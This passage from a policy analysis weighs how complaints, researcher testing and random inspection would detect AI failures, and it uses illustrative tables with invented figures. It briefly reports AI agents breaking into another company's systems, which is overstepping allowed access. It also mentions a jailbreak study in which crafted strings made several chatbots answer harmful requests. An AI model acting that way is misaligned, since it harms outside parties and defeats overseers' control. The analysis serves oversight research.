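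| Slow psychological harm | Plausible | Plausible | Plausible | Documented: FTC chatbot inquiry | Documented: OpenAI subpoena |
| Faults shared across models | Unsupported | Plausible | Documented: attacks that worked on several chatbots | Plausible | Plausible |
| Failures inside a developer | Unsupported | Unsupported | Documented: METR, by invitation | Documented: AI Office requests | Plausible |

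A documented case does not show that a group usually finds that kind of failure, or even that there was a failure. The court in Mobley v. Workday has not decided whether Workday's tools discriminate, and New York's regulator found no unlawful discrimination when it investigated the Apple Card.

In 2023, a data breach exposed ChatGPT users' conversations and payment information. Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, opened an investigation and gave the company 20 days to report what it had done to comply. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy, fixed several of the problems and restored access that spring.

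Researchers can find discrimination that no patient could have noticed. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues studied software from Optum, owned by the insurer UnitedHealth, that helped choose patients for extra care by predicting how much each patient would cost. Because the American health system had spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, the software underestimated how much care Black patients needed. The researchers could show this because they had the records of a large hospital. Within days, New York's insurance and health regulators told UnitedHealth to either show that the software did not discriminate or stop using it.

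The two documented entries for slow psychological harm are weaker evidence than they seem, because both investigations followed lawsuits over teenagers' deaths. There is no clear example yet of any group triggering scrutiny of this kind of harm before it led to a visible crisis. The Human Line Project's accounts suggest that relatives may be able to, but those families wrote to a support group, not an investigator.

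Researchers are well placed to find faults that several models share, because they can run the same test on each one. In 2023 a team from Carnegie Mellon University and other institutions used open models to develop strings of text that also made ChatGPT, Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude answer harmful requests. The team told the companies before publishing. A user who came across such a string would probably know only that one chatbot had behaved strangely.

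Complaints are least useful for finding failures inside a developer. If a dangerous test harms nobody outside the company, no complaints from outsiders should be expected, however easy the complaint form is to use. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that developers can collect comprehensive data about their own systems' failures.

There may be a lot to find there. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* in September that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were examining tens of thousands of security incidents. Many may have been minor, but the figure is far larger than any public collection of agent failures. Britain's AI Security Institute also reported an agent incident in the summer, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's analysis *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*. Hugging Face could detect its own breach because OpenAI's agents had entered its systems.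 If the agents had stayed inside OpenAI's systems, outsiders would have had nothing to report.

### How one trigger leads to another

These groups often depend on each other, because the one that notices a failure may be unable to demand an explanation. Obermeyer's team could measure the bias in Optum's software, and the regulators could order UnitedHealth to respond. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, METR investigated independently (Torreggiani, Rogers and Chowdhury, 2026, *AI adoption should not outpace our ability to control it*), and the European Commission later demanded information from OpenAI.

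A published finding can also prompt complaints from people who had not understood what happened to them. Suppose a researcher publishes tests showing that the hiring tool in the first example favours younger applicants, and names the tool and the employers that use it. If 2 percent of the 10,000 affected applicants recognise their own case, and 5 percent of those complain, the authority can expect ten complaints instead of 0.5. The complaints would add dates, rejection emails and the names of people willing to testify, which her tests could not provide.

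But this effect favours failures that somebody has already found. A famous chatbot can attract a lawsuit, then news coverage, then more complaints and finally a group of attorneys general, while an obscure benefits system attracts none of these. The later complaints may also add little evidence if most repeat what the complainants have read. An authority that treated each complaint as an independent discovery would overestimate how much it knew about the chatbot and how safe the benefits system was.

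### Three combinations of triggers

The formula can also show what an authority gains by adding other triggers to open complaints. Suppose the authority investigates a product after three complaints. Each year, researchers test half of all popular chatbots and a tenth of hiring tools, with an 80 percent chance of finding an existing fault. Inspectors examine a random tenth of all products and developers, with the same chance of success. The table gives the chance that someone finds each failure within a year. All of its inputs are invented, and it assumes that the three methods work independently.

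| Failure | Open complaints alone | Complaints and researcher testing | Both, plus random inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shocking chatbot reply | 83% | 90% | 90% |
| Biased hiring tool | 1% | 9% | 17% |
| Failure inside a developer that harms no outsider | 0% | 0% | 8% |

For the chatbot, complaints account for most of the detection, and inspection adds less than one percentage point. For the hiring tool, researchers and inspectors each add about eight points. Only inspection finds the failure inside the developer, and only if inspectors can see internal records. An inspector limited to the public product would have no advantage over a researcher.

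Lowering the number of complaints needed to start an investigation would improve the chance of finding the hiring tool's bias more than adding both of the other methods. If the authority investigated after one complaint instead of three, complaints alone would give it a 39 percent chance of finding the bias, and all three methods together would give it 49 percent. But it would then have to investigate every product that anyone complained about, even when the complainant was wrong. New York City could easily have done this for hiring software, since it received only two complaints in two years, but an authority that received thousands would have trouble.

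The table probably overstates how much researchers add. They often choose subjects that are already in the news, so they may test products that people have already complained about. If researchers tested only hiring tools that had already drawn three complaints, they would add nothing to the 1 percent. Random inspection avoids this problem because an obscure tool is as likely to be selected as a famous one.

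The table leaves out that inspectors will spend most of their time on products with nothing wrong. If they come from the team that handles complaints, the authority will get to fewer of the failures people have already reported. The first inspections would therefore be most valuable for products whose failures outsiders can't see, such as hiring tools and unreleased AI models, and least valuable for chatbots whose users already complain.
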